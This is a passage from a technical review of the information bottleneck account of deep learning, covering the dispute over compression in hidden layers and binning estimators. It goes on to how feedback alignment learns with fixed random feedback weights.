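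They supported the claim about noise with an argument and a coincidence in timing. They reasoned that once the training error is low, random steps spread the weights over all the settings that keep it low. This makes the weights as random as the error allows, which should leave T with as little information about X as possible. They left the rigorous version of that last step to other work. A more direct test would be to remove the noise and see whether compression still happens.

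They also used the noise to explain why depth helps. A network with one hidden layer had not reached a good level of information about the labels after 10,000 epochs, while one with six hidden layers had all of it at the output within 400. The time random diffusion takes grows exponentially with the amount of compression, so dividing the compression between layers should save time. In suitable units, six units of compression take e⁶ ≈ 403 steps in one layer, but 6 × e ≈ 16 steps if each of six layers does one unit. But the timing fits this explanation poorly. In the main experiment, the noisy phase had barely begun by epoch 400. If the six-layer network changed phase at about the same time, it had its label information before noise could have caused much compression.

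The two-phase account is still in use. For example, *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) draws on it to treat the training of large language models as lossy compression.

### An account of where layers end up

Every network in the 2017 experiment learned by backpropagation, and neither I(X;T) nor I(T;Y) was used to change the weights. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby calculated both from the activities to describe what training had done. If their account is right, it identifies where in the information plane a layer ends up but gives no rule for getting there. The position doesn't even determine the weights, since any invertible recoding of a layer leaves both coordinates unchanged.

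A network trained by feedback alignment might follow the same path in the information plane. That would not show that feedback alignment works by raising information about the labels, just as the 2017 plots do not show this for backpropagation.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested that gradient descent is unnecessary for the compression phase, and that a simpler random search might do the job faster. But in their account, label information, I(T;Y), rises mainly in the fitting phase, when the average gradient is strongest. If random search replaced gradient descent only in the compression phase, most of the increase in I(T;Y) would still come from gradient descent.

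### When the input determines the label

In most classification datasets each input has exactly one correct label, so Y is a function of X. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the information bottleneck objective is much less interesting in this case.

A layer cannot have more information about the label than about the input, so I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T). Therefore

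I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(T;Y)

If β is below 1, the right-hand side is never negative, and a constant T, which keeps no information, achieves the minimum of zero. If β is above 1, the right-hand side is lowest when I(T;Y) reaches its maximum, H(Y), and a T that copies the label and keeps nothing else achieves this. The compromises between these two extremes are optimal only at β = 1, where they all tie.

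The optimal compromises between compression and prediction can also be uninteresting. Suppose there are ten equally common digits, so that H(Y) ≈ 3.32 bits, and an encoder outputs the correct digit half the time and a blank otherwise. Its output carries 1.66 bits about the input and the same amount about the label, which puts it exactly on the optimal curve. Similarly, the objective gives no reason to prefer a code for photographs that merges border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots over one that discards information at random.

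Kolchinsky and colleagues also showed that the layers of an accurate classifier cannot trade label information for compression. If the network makes no errors, its last hidden layer must have all H(Y) bits of information about the label, and so must every earlier layer. Deeper layers can still have less information about the input. In the 2017 account, however, deeper layers give up some label information to compress the input. The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, because the labels in the 12-bit task were noisy, but the noise was only about 0.01 bits. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that all three objections still hold approximately when labels are nearly deterministic.

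They tested this on MNIST with a noisy hidden layer of two units. At every β they tried, training found one of only three kinds of solution: no compression, ten tight clusters with one for each digit, or a single cluster for everything. The switch to a single cluster came at a β of about 2.2 instead of the predicted 1, which they put down to practical details of the optimisation. *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based on a Mapping Approach* (2025) reports that a newer method's solutions for MNIST also crowded together, near the point where T is a copy of the label.

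They fix this by maximising I(T;Y) − β I(X;T)², where β now multiplies the compression term. Up to H(Y), each extra bit about the input can add one bit about the label. The original objective applies a constant penalty per bit, so it is best to keep either all of these bits or none. Squaring makes the penalty for each additional bit increase as 2β I(X;T), so the objective is highest where this penalty reaches 1, which is at 2 bits when β = 0.25.

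On MNIST, the repaired objective found intermediate solutions, such as ones with six or three clusters, but the groupings meant little. One three-cluster solution put the digits 1 and 7 each in its own cluster and the other eight digits in the third, and other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently.

### Trying to train on the objective

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, considered training a deterministic network on the IB objective itself. If the inputs vary continuously and the units use a function such as tanh, I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights, so the objective cannot be usefully minimised. If the inputs form a finite dataset, the objective is finite but changes only when two examples start or stop producing the same hidden-layer activity, so its gradient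 is zero almost everywhere.

Amjad and Geiger noted that one would then need a method that does not use gradients. Such a method would also have trouble, because most small changes to the weights would leave the objective unchanged.

Like mutual information, the information bottleneck objective does not measure how easily a readout can use the layer. Amjad and Geiger constructed pairs of networks with the same value of the objective, where a single threshold separated the classes in one network's output but the other needed a more complicated rule. In other pairs with equal values, one network was much more robust to slight input noise than the other.

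One repair is to add noise to the activities, which makes I(X;T) finite. It also makes distance matter, because noise makes classes that lie close together hard to tell apart. Another is to treat the output probabilities as a random guess at the label and measure the information in the guess, which gives training a gradient to follow. A third is to replace the two terms of the objective with quantities that are easier to optimise, usually cross-entropy for the label term and a computable upper bound for I(X;T). A later section covers rules that use kernel measures of dependence instead.

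Several groups had by then reported good results from training on "information bottleneck" objectives. Amjad and Geiger pointed out that all of them had used modifications of this kind, and argued that the modifications were at least partly responsible for the results. The modified objectives favour tight, well-separated clusters for each class, while mutual information by itself does not depend on such geometry. Amjad and Geiger suggested that designing penalties directly for the wanted properties may be better.

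Another objection is that the original theory takes the encoder as fixed in advance, but a network learns its encoder from the same examples that researchers then use to measure it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a counterexample by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, an encoder that memorises the training labels and still appears well compressed. If T is the memorised label of each training example, then on the training set I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both equal H(Y), which is the ideal point on the curve, whatever the encoder does with new inputs.

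Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, dealt with this by adding a term for how much the encoder depends on its training set, and so proved the first rigorous bound on generalisation error based on the information bottleneck. They concluded that controlling the bottleneck is one way to limit the error but "not the only or necessary way", whereas Tishby and Zaslavsky had called compression necessary.

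## The dispute over compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed in 2017 that training has a compression phase, that compression makes networks generalise, and that the noise of stochastic gradient descent causes the compression. *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) tested all three claims and concluded that none holds in general. The 2019 update of that paper traces the 2017 findings to the assumptions needed to get a finite I(X;T) from a deterministic network.

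### The same experiment with another activation function

Saxe and colleagues reran the 12-bit experiment with the original code, and the tanh network again showed both phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, so they divided the range up to the largest activity the network reached during training into 100 bins. I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still generalised well.

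The result was the same on the MNIST digits, with larger networks and a different estimator, which treats each activity as the centre of a small Gaussian distribution. The tanh network compressed, but in the ReLU network only the output layer did, and that layer used sigmoid units, which flatten at both ends as tanh does.

### Three neurons

To find out why the activation function matters, Saxe and colleagues reduced the network to one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input X follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The hidden unit computes h = f(wX), where w is its incoming weight and f is its activation function. T is the bin that h falls into. Since X determines T, no uncertainty about T remains once X is known, and

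I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that h lands in bin i, which has lower edge bᵢ and upper edge bᵢ₊₁. If f always increases, as tanh does, this probability comes straight from the bell curve:

pᵢ = P( f⁻¹(bᵢ)/w ≤ X < f⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w )

Saxe and colleagues used 30 bins for tanh, but four are enough to show the effect. Let the bins have width 0.5, with edges at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Since tanh reaches 0.5 when its input is about 0.549, the unit lands in one of the two outer bins whenever X is further from zero than 0.549/w. For ReLU, let the bins also have width 0.5, starting at zero and continuing upwards as far as necessary. The binned information, in bits, is then:

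| Weight w | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.81 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 4.8 |

With a small weight, the tanh unit stays close to zero and uses only the two inner bins, so T gives only the sign of X, which is 1 bit. At w = 0.81, the four bins are equally likely and the information peaks at 2 bits. With a large weight, the unit saturates, meaning nearly every input pushes it close to −1 or 1. T again gives only the sign, and the information falls back towards 1 bit.

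A ReLU is flat on only one side. Half of the inputs are negative and always give zero, but the outputs for the other half spread over more and more bins as the weight grows. Once the weight is large, each doubling of it adds about half a bit of information, and this growth has no limit.

In a tanh network that starts with small weights and ends with saturated units, binned information will therefore rise and then fall. Saxe and colleagues argue that the network has to saturate to compute most functions of practical interest. Saturation also explains another observation from 2017, that learning slows down when compression begins. Backpropagation multiplies each error signal by the slope of the activation function, and a saturated unit has a slope close to zero.

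### What a binned estimate measures

Without bins, the information in the three-neuron model is infinite. For any nonzero weight, the exact value of tanh(wX) determines X exactly, and specifying a real number exactly can take infinitely many bits. With bins, the measured information grows without limit as the bins get narrower, eventually by about one bit each time their width is halved.

In the 12-bit experiment, the true value of I(X;T) is finite, but for almost all weights it stays at 12 bits. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, replotted that experiment with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves approached a flat line at 12 bits. The fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted must therefore have been in the entropy of the binned activities rather than in I(X;T). That entropy is low when many inputs produce activities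 within a bin's width of each other.

Binning a layer is roughly equivalent to adding noise to its computed activity. The networks of 2017 contained no such noise, in training or in use, so the experimenter has to choose how much to assume. Multiplying all the incoming weights of a layer of linear units by ten and dividing all its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs and generalisation unchanged, but raises the layer's binned information. Saxe and colleagues made the same point with a family of linear networks that differ in measured information but not in what they compute. A better estimator would not settle the dispute, because the disagreement is about how much noise to assume.

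### Compression without generalisation, and the reverse

Saxe and colleagues avoided estimators altogether by using linear networks. If the inputs are Gaussian and every unit is linear, every layer's activity is Gaussian too, and a formula gives the mutual information exactly for an assumed noise level. They generated data from a "teacher" network with random weights, added noise to its outputs, and trained a "student" network to match them. One student generalised well. Another, trained on exactly as many examples as it had inputs, the worst case for linear networks, overfitted badly. I(X;T) did not fall during training in either student.

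They then trained tanh networks on only 30% of the 12-bit patterns. These networks overfitted modestly and compressed substantially. Together with the earlier runs, this gives examples of networks that compress and generalise, that only compress, that only generalise, and that do neither.

To test the third claim, Saxe and colleagues trained the same networks with and without random sampling, using either a single randomly chosen example at each step or the gradient over the entire training set. The tanh networks compressed in both versions. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had linked compression to a change from a steady average gradient to a noisy one, but Saxe and colleagues found this change in every network they examined, including those that never compressed.

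They also found a gap in the argument. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reasoned that noise spreads the weights as widely as a low training error allows, and that T should therefore contain as little information as possible about X. But this spread in the weights is across training runs, while uncertainty about X given T is across inputs to one trained network. A network whose weights are drawn from a wide distribution therefore need not discard information about X.

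Still, we would expect a network that learns to ignore noise to lose some information about it. Saxe and colleagues tested this with a linear student network that had 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that didn't. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose briefly and then fell, while information about the other 30 grew. The network discarded the irrelevant information during fitting rather than afterwards, and the total showed no compression phase. This supports part of the original intuition about compression, but a plot of total I(X;T) can completely hide the loss of irrelevant information.

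### Clusters

While the 2018 paper was under review, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a public reply that accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. Saxe and colleagues responded with two further estimators and still found no compression in ReLU networks. Noshad and colleagues later applied another estimator to the disputed ReLU example and found both phases.

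Goldfeld and colleagues changed the network instead of the estimator, adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during and after training. Because the noise is part of the network, I(X;T) is finite and depends on the weights. On MNIST, networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1 made about 50 errors on 10,000 images, as did an ordinary network. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the number of errors rose to about 2,200.

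Goldfeld and colleagues illustrated compression with a single noisy tanh unit and four equally common inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 had one label, and 3 had the other. When the weight is zero, all four inputs give the same output apart from noise, so the output carries no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart and the information rises, up to a maximum of 2 bits if all four inputs can be distinguished. The unit then saturates, and the outputs for the three inputs with the same label merge one after another at the lower end of its range. The information dips each time. If the three merge completely, 0.81 bits remain, which is the entropy of the label.

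The 12-bit network with noisy tanh units behaved similarly. In its fifth layer, I(X;T) grew until about epoch 28 while the activities spread out. From about epoch 80 it fell, as activities with the same label gathered in opposite corners of the layer's range. To check that this clustering caused the fall, Goldfeld and colleagues trained the network again with a penalty that keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to unit length and at right angles, which stops most units from saturating. The clusters and the compression both disappeared. The network did slightly better without them, with a test accuracy of 98% against 97%, and its loss on test data no longer rose late in training.

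Their results also correct Saxe and colleagues on one point, showing that saturation is only one way to form clusters. A noisy linear version of the 12-bit network compressed, and so did a small network of leaky ReLUs, which don't saturate. The activation function affects how likely compression is but doesn't determine whether it happens.

The link between clusters and information also depends on the noise level. When Goldfeld and colleagues doubled the noise in the 12-bit tanh network from 0.005 to 0.01, the clusters still formed but compression was very mild. The larger noise had blurred neighbouring activities together from the beginning, so little information was lost when they moved closer. They concluded that researchers should study the clusters directly. For the original deterministic networks, binned information still usefully measures clustering, as long as nobody mistakes it for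 I(X;T).

Even that use fails in large layers. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, Goldfeld and colleagues sorted each unit's activity into only two bins, and nearly all of the 10,000 test images still produced different patterns in every layer throughout training. Distances between activities did reveal clusters in the last two layers.

### ReLU networks that compress

Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, studied networks with up to 1,500 units per layer, far too many for binning. They used a formula from statistical physics that gives the entropy of a very wide layer when its weights are sufficiently random. To keep the weights random enough, they wrote each weight matrix as a diagonal matrix between two fixed random rotations and trained only the diagonal. They proved the formula for two layers of random weights,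 checked it numerically on trained linear networks, and assumed that it holds for trained nonlinear networks.

Their data came from hidden codes of 100 random numbers. A random linear map turned each code into 500 correlated inputs, and the label was the sign of the code's first number, so the other 99 were irrelevant to it. I(X;T) fell in every hidden layer, including the ReLU layers, apart from a short initial rise in some layers. Test accuracy reached 99.1%.

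This doesn't fit the rule that tanh compresses and ReLU doesn't. Irrelevant inputs alone cannot explain the difference, since the linear student with 70 of them showed no overall compression. Correlations between inputs may matter, because Saxe and colleagues gave their students independent inputs with equal variance. They warned that real data might differ in this respect. Gabrié and colleagues found no clear link between compression and generalisation, and the deeper layers did not compress more than the earlier ones, contrary to the 2017 account.

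Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, listed 20 studies. Six observed compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Six of the 20 rejected a causal link between compression and generalisation, including one that Shwartz-Ziv himself wrote with Alemi. Geiger concluded that most of the reported compression was compatible with activities shrinking or clustering, whichever estimator was used, and that good classification does not seem to need a minimal representation. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that compression can come early or late in training, depending on the initial weights.

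### Rounding inside the network

Lorenzen and colleagues computed I(X;T) exactly, without adding noise, by training networks that round each unit's activity to one of 256 values (8 bits) before passing it on. Earlier studies binned the activity outside the network, so the next layer still received the full activity. Here, later layers lose any information that the rounding removes. Engineers use such networks on phones and other small devices, so these networks are less artificial than ones with added noise.

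They trained 50 tanh networks and 50 ReLU networks on the 12-bit task. Their results support both sides in part:

- In the tanh networks, the output layer and the last hidden layer fitted the labels and then compressed. The earlier layers kept nearly all their information throughout.
- In the ReLU networks, the hidden layers fitted the labels but did not compress. Only the output layer did.

A tanh network with coarse activities does lose information late in training, so the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found in 2017 was not purely an artefact of binning. But it occurs in fewer layers than they reported, and it depends on the activation function, as Saxe and colleagues had said.

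Lorenzen and colleagues also tried rounding to 4 bits, or 16 values per unit. The plots then looked more like the binned ones from 2017, but the networks fitted the data less well. The 30 bins of the original experiment correspond to about 4.9 bits, so the binning probably discarded detail that the real network was using.

On MNIST, a ReLU network that narrowed to two units showed slight compression and reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks without the narrow layer exceeded 95%, and almost none of their layers lost any information, even with 8-bit activities.

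### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Rounding can go further, to units that are only on or off. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, used such units to find out when measurements of this kind are reliable. A layer of D binary units has 2ᴰ possible patterns. If D is large, every test example produces a different pattern, and the estimated entropy of N examples is log₂ N whatever the true value. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated that 10,000 examples are enough for about ten units, and 800 for about seven.

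By this standard most earlier estimates are unreliable, and Nothnagel and Geiger count those of Lorenzen and colleagues among them. A layer of eight units with 8-bit activities has about 10¹⁹ possible activity patterns. The objection is sound for MNIST, where the images are a sample from a much larger population. It is weaker for the 12-bit task. Lorenzen and colleagues computed the information over all 4,096 possible inputs, so a value stuck at 12 bits is correct.

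Nothnagel and Geiger then trained 375 binary networks on the 12-bit task and three sets of images, and mainly measured layers narrow enough to give reliable values. In a large majority, I(X;T) ended at least 25% below its peak. One network trained on MNIST ended with barely more than log₂ 10 bits, which suggests that its last hidden layer had collapsed to about one pattern per digit. In the examples they plotted, the peak came at the first epoch, so these networks did not show the initial rise seen in the 2017 plots. A binary unit with small random weights already switches on and off at random, whereas a tanh unit with small weights stays near zero and occupies few bins.

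They also asked whether networks with less information about the input, I(X;T), were more accurate. Across 19 combinations of task, design and layer, the rank correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy was significantly positive in twelve, meaning that more compressed networks tended to be less accurate. It was significantly negative in four and unclear in three. The twelve included all four layers measured on the 12-bit task, though two of those were too wide for reliable estimates. A low I(X;T) can mean that a layer has discarded irrelevant information or that it has failed to learn relevant information. The networks were small, so the results may not carry over to larger ones, but they are the most trustworthy evidence so far on the second of the 2017 claims, and they mostly count against it.

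Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tried to repair the theory by replacing I(X;T) with a measure based on synergy, the information that several inputs carry about an answer only when taken together, as in the XOR problem. For each input feature, they measured how much that feature alone reveals about the network's correct answers and how much all the other features reveal without it. They used the average of these quantities as their measure of complexity. With this measure they found a compression phase for all five activation functions they tried, including ReLU, while the standard measure showed one only for tanh. They also found compression phases in image networks and in the language model BERT.

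The new measure doesn't support the claim about hidden layers, because it relates only the network's inputs to its outputs and gives one curve for the whole network. If the network makes no errors, its outputs equal the labels, and the measure depends only on the dataset. A fall in the measure during training can show something interesting about how the network combines its inputs, but it doesn't show that a layer is losing information about X. Westphal and colleagues also still estimate their quantities mainly by binning.

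The largest networks measured so far are language models. *Learning is Forgetting* tracked the OLMo2 models through their initial training on text. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models first gained information about the text that follows a word, then slowly lost information about the word itself and the text before it. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but did not properly complete the second. Across 47 models from several developers, those with a higher ratio of output information to input information did better on benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.52. Output information alone did not predict performance (0.08).

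The estimator behind these figures scales every activity to the same length, compares its direction with a set of random directions, and assigns it partly to each, which is a soft form of binning. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a transformer almost certainly gives different prompts different activities, so the exact information about the input can't have fallen. The measured fall means that activities for different words came to point in more similar directions. *Learning is Forgetting* presents its values as useful for comparing models on the same text, not as true entropies. The correlations between this geometric quantity and benchmark scores are real, but they come from models that differ in many other ways.

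Spiridonov and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how well a linear decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. To separate the effect of training from that of the design, they compared each trained layer with a layer of the same shape and random weights. In 10 of 13 image networks, the decoder reconstructed the input slightly less well on average from the trained layers. The largest drop, in AlexNet, was 10 percentage points of the input's variance, and in several networks the difference was close to zero.

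Small averages can hide larger changes that cancel out. When Spiridonov and colleagues copied only the trained layers' directions onto random weights, the input usually became easier to reconstruct. Copying only how strongly the layers weight those directions, or only how often their units are active, made reconstruction harder in all 13 networks. Training therefore makes layers more selective in some respects but helps them preserve the input in others. Because the experiments used networks that had already been trained, they cannot show whether layers become more selective in a separate late phase.

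### Whether label information really rises

The critics objected to the claim about compression. They did not challenge the account's other, less surprising claim, that hidden layers come to carry more information about the labels early in training. An information-based explanation of feedback alignment needs only this second claim.

I(T;Y) is easier to estimate reliably than I(X;T) in one respect. With a finite set of labels, I(T;Y) cannot exceed H(Y), so it is always finite, and Geiger argues that a suitable estimator with enough data can come close to the true value. But in a deterministic network that keeps its inputs distinct, the true value cannot rise, so an accurate estimate would be a flat line. Any rise in the plotted estimate is therefore also caused by the binning.

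In the three-neuron model, the measured label information can rise and fall when only the size of a unit's weight changes. Suppose the label is whether X is greater than 1, which is true of about 16% of inputs, so that H(Y) is about 0.63 bits. The exact activity of a tanh unit determines the label at every positive weight, so the true information is always 0.63 bits. With the four bins used earlier, the estimate at w = 0.1 is only 0.18 bits, because the bins distinguish only the sign of X. At w = 0.549, a bin edge falls exactly at X = 1, and the estimate reaches 0.63. At w = 50, it is back at 0.18.

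Geiger points out that estimates also need not obey the data processing inequality, although the true quantities do, so a deeper layer can appear to contain more label information than the layer that feeds it. A network can't classify well unless its layers fit the labels, but the fitting phase may not show up in the plot if the bins are badly chosen.

The rise in I(T;Y) is sometimes real. Lorenzen and colleagues computed I(T;Y) exactly in the 8-bit networks and found that it increased in the last hidden layer with tanh units and in all the hidden layers with ReLUs. The true value can rise in those networks because rounding loses information. In ordinary networks, the rise is better understood as an increase in usable information, meaning that examples with different labels move far enough apart for a readout of limited precision to separate them. Kleinman and colleagues measured that increase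 directly.

These studies trained their networks by following a gradient or, for rounded and binary units, a close substitute. Their plots therefore don't show that label information would also rise under a rule that ignores the gradient. Testing for such a rise with bins would require ruling out growing weights first, since a rule that only enlarged the weights could produce it.

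## Feedback alignment and the explanation by gradients

The usual explanation for the success of feedback alignment (FA) is that training brings its updates into rough agreement with the gradient. Proofs and measurements support this explanation in small networks. In larger networks, FA's updates can agree with the gradient while the network still learns very little.

### Three ways to send the error back

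With one hidden layer, FA replaces the backpropagation signal Wᵀe with Be, where B is the fixed random matrix. In a deeper network, FA passes the signal down layer by layer, through a new random matrix at each step. Direct feedback alignment (DFA) skips the intermediate layers and sends the output error straight to each hidden layer:

| Rule | Signal to the last hidden layer | Signal to an earlier hidden layer l |
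|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Wᵀe | Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁ |
| FA | Be | Bₗ₊₁ δₗ₊₁ |
| DFA | Be | Bₗ e |

Here Wₗ₊₁ is the matrix of forward weights from layer l to the next layer, and δₗ is the layer's signal multiplied by the slopes of its activation functions. Each rule changes the layer's incoming weights by η δₗ Tₗ₋₁ᵀ. The output weights follow the exact gradient under all three rules, because the output error is available at the output layer.

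The two-unit network from the background section, with outgoing weights of 2 and −1, shows how FA can go wrong. Its output was 0.5 instead of 1, and backpropagation sent the units the signals 1 and −0.5. Suppose the random feedback weights are 0.3 and 0.8. FA then sends 0.15 and 0.4, so the second unit's incoming weight goes up when it should go down. With a step size of 0.1 and the outgoing weights held fixed, the output falls to 0.49 and the error grows. But in training the outgoing weights also change, to 2.025 and −0.975, and with both updates the output rises to about 0.516.

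### The first experiments

*Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2014) found that FA reduced the error of a small linear network as quickly as backpropagation did. During training, the angle between Be and Wᵀe shrank from about 90 degrees, which is typical of two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space, but it did not reach zero.

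On MNIST, a network with 1,000 hidden units had an error rate of 2.1% when trained with FA and 2.4% with backpropagation, averaged over 20 runs. Lillicrap and colleagues chose the learning rate and the size of the starting weights to suit backpropagation, so the comparison did not favour FA, although they picked the scale of B by hand. On an artificial task that benefits from depth, FA did better with two hidden layers than with one, which suggests that its signals were still useful after passing through two random matrices.

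*Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Nøkland, 2016) introduced DFA and compared it with backpropagation and FA. In a fully connected network with seven hidden layers, the error rates on MNIST were 2.16% for backpropagation, 2.20% for FA and 2.32% for DFA. With 100 hidden layers, only DFA learned, reaching an error rate of 3.9%. Nøkland attributed backpropagation's failure to the very simple starting weights, since others had trained networks of that depth with better ones.

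With convolutional networks, a gap appeared between backpropagation and both FA and DFA. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 22.5% for backpropagation, 27.1% for FA and 26.9% for DFA.

### How learning makes random feedback useful

If the hidden activity moves a small distance along Be, the loss falls at a rate proportional to

eᵀWBe

Gradient alignment means that the angle between the two signals, Wᵀe and Be, is below 90 degrees, so their inner product, eᵀWBe, is positive. The hidden layer's update then reduces the loss, even if it is far from the direction of steepest descent. In the two-unit example, WB was 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.2, so the hidden update raised the loss.

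Since B is fixed, eᵀWBe can go from negative or zero to positive only if W changes. FA causes this change indirectly, through the incoming weights. Each update adds a multiple of B e Xᵀ to them, so if they start near zero, the hidden activity T soon consists mostly of earlier errors multiplied by B. The output weights W then change by η e Tᵀ, which is close to a multiple of e eᵀBᵀ. Because errors tend to keep their direction from one step to the next, these changes accumulate, W comes to resemble Bᵀ, and eᵀWBe becomes positive.

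According to this account, FA should fail if W cannot change. Consistent with this, Nøkland reports that FA and DFA do not reduce the loss when the layers above the trained layer are frozen, whereas backpropagation does. In another experiment, he trained the upper layers with backpropagation on top of a fixed random first layer, then began training the first layer with DFA. The training error rose at first, then fell to zero after about 50 epochs.

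The smallest possible network makes the process exact. Let the input always be 1, with an incoming weight v and an outgoing weight w, so that the output is ŷ = wv. The target is 1 and the error is e = 1 − wv. With a feedback weight b and very small steps, FA gives

dv/dt = b e

dw/dt = v e

Backpropagation would have w in place of b in the first equation. If both weights start at zero, backpropagation never moves them. FA moves v in the direction of b, and the second equation then moves w in the same direction. Dividing one equation by the other gives dw/dv = v/b, so the quantity

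w − v²/(2b)

stays constant throughout training. From zero weights it stays at zero, so w = v²/(2b), which always has the sign of b. With b = 0.5, this means w = v², and learning stops when v³ = 1, at v = w = 1. With b = −0.5 it stops at v = w = −1, which is equally correct. The random feedback weight determines which of the two solutions the network finds, and it is the one for which that feedback has the right sign.

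From other starting points, FA can bring the error to zero even though the hidden weight moves the wrong way throughout. With b = 0.5, v = −2 and w = −1, the output is 2, which is too high. FA moves v to about −2.13, which on its own would raise the output, but it also moves w to about −0.47, which brings the output down to the target of 1. Lillicrap and colleagues found a region of such starting points in the same network and noted that starting near zero avoids it. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that the hidden updates are aligned with the gradient, because the output layer follows its own gradient and can compensate for hidden updates that aren't.

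### What the linear theorem proves

Lillicrap and colleagues proved that FA reduces the error to zero under these conditions:

- The network is linear with one hidden layer, and the correct answer is a linear function of the input.
- The inputs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- Training takes infinitely small steps, each averaged over all possible inputs.
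- The columns of B are linearly independent. A random B almost always meets this condition if there are at least as many hidden units as outputs.
- All forward weights start at zero. (The proof allows some other starting points, but they depend on B.)

The proof uses a matrix version of the constant from the scalar example. With zero starting weights it reads

BW + WᵀBᵀ = W₀W₀ᵀ

Let E be the difference between the correct linear map and the network's map, WW₀. Lillicrap and colleagues used the matrix equation to show that the sum of the squared entries of BE never increases, and that it can stop falling only when E is zero.

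This result covers cases where training the output layer alone would fail. If there are fewer hidden units than inputs, random incoming weights almost certainly discard something the answer depends on. The error can then reach zero only if the hidden layer learns what to keep, so the random feedback must carry useful signals.

The same equation also guarantees alignment in one case. Multiplying it by Be on the right and by its transpose on the left gives

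2 eᵀBᵀBWBe = |W₀ᵀBe|²

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. If the columns of B have equal length and are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random columns in a wide layer, multiplying a vector by BᵀB only scales it by a positive number. Then eᵀWBe is never negative, and the FA signal is never more than 90 degrees from the backpropagation signal.

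FA may also do more than roughly approximate gradient descent. Lillicrap and colleagues compared its signal with that of an approximate Gauss–Newton method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account and replaces Wᵀ with the pseudoinverse of W (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one). When the weights started small, the FA signal soon became closer to the Gauss–Newton signal than to the backpropagation signal. Their analysis of why this happens was only suggestive.

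### A conserved quantity for every hidden unit

The constant in the scalar example has a counterpart in nonlinear networks. Robertson and Koyejo (2024), in *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks*, proved that there is one for every hidden unit in a network of ReLUs or leaky ReLUs. Write v for the list of a unit's incoming weights, w for its outgoing weights and b for the random feedback weights that stand in for w. Under FA with very small steps, the quantity

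b·w − ½|v|²

stays constant, whatever the loss, as long as it is differentiable.

With one hidden layer, b·w and ½|v|² grow at the same rate. For an example with input x, b·w grows at the rate (b·e) φ(v·x), and ½|v|² grows at the rate (b·e) φ′(v·x)(v·x). These are equal because φ is a ReLU, whose output equals its slope multiplied by its input.

A unit's incoming weights can therefore grow only if its outgoing weights gain overlap with the feedback weights. Robertson and Koyejo's results on MNIST digits with a fifth of the training labels wrong were consistent with this law, although the deviations were larger in narrower networks. The law doesn't imply that the incoming weights will grow, and Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why alignment increases during training. Their proof that the loss converges applies only to two-layer networks with leaky ReLUs, a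 single output and data that are easy to separate.

Robertson and Koyejo also tested whether better alignment leads to better accuracy. They compared FA with a variant, sign-FA, whose feedback weights always have the same signs as the current forward weights. This guarantees some alignment but requires transporting one bit per weight. They trained a small convolutional network on subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. With 10 classes, accuracy was 55.2% for FA, 74.1% for sign-FA and 75.8% for gradient descent. With 50 classes, it was 32.6%, 48.9% and 50.6%. Correcting only the signs of the feedback therefore closed most of the gap, which is hard to explain unless agreement with the gradient matters.

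### Align, then memorise

If a network has a single output and W aligns exactly with the feedback vector, the hidden layer receives the same signal as under backpropagation, up to a scale factor, but the direction of W can no longer be adjusted to fit the data. Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2021), in *Align, then memorise*, showed how training overcomes this constraint. They derived equations for a two-layer student network learning from a teacher network, in the limit of very many inputs and unlimited data.

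Training had two phases. First, the student's output weights grew along the feedback vector until they were perfectly aligned with it, while the test error plateaued. The weights then moved partly out of alignment to fit the data, and the error fell to zero.

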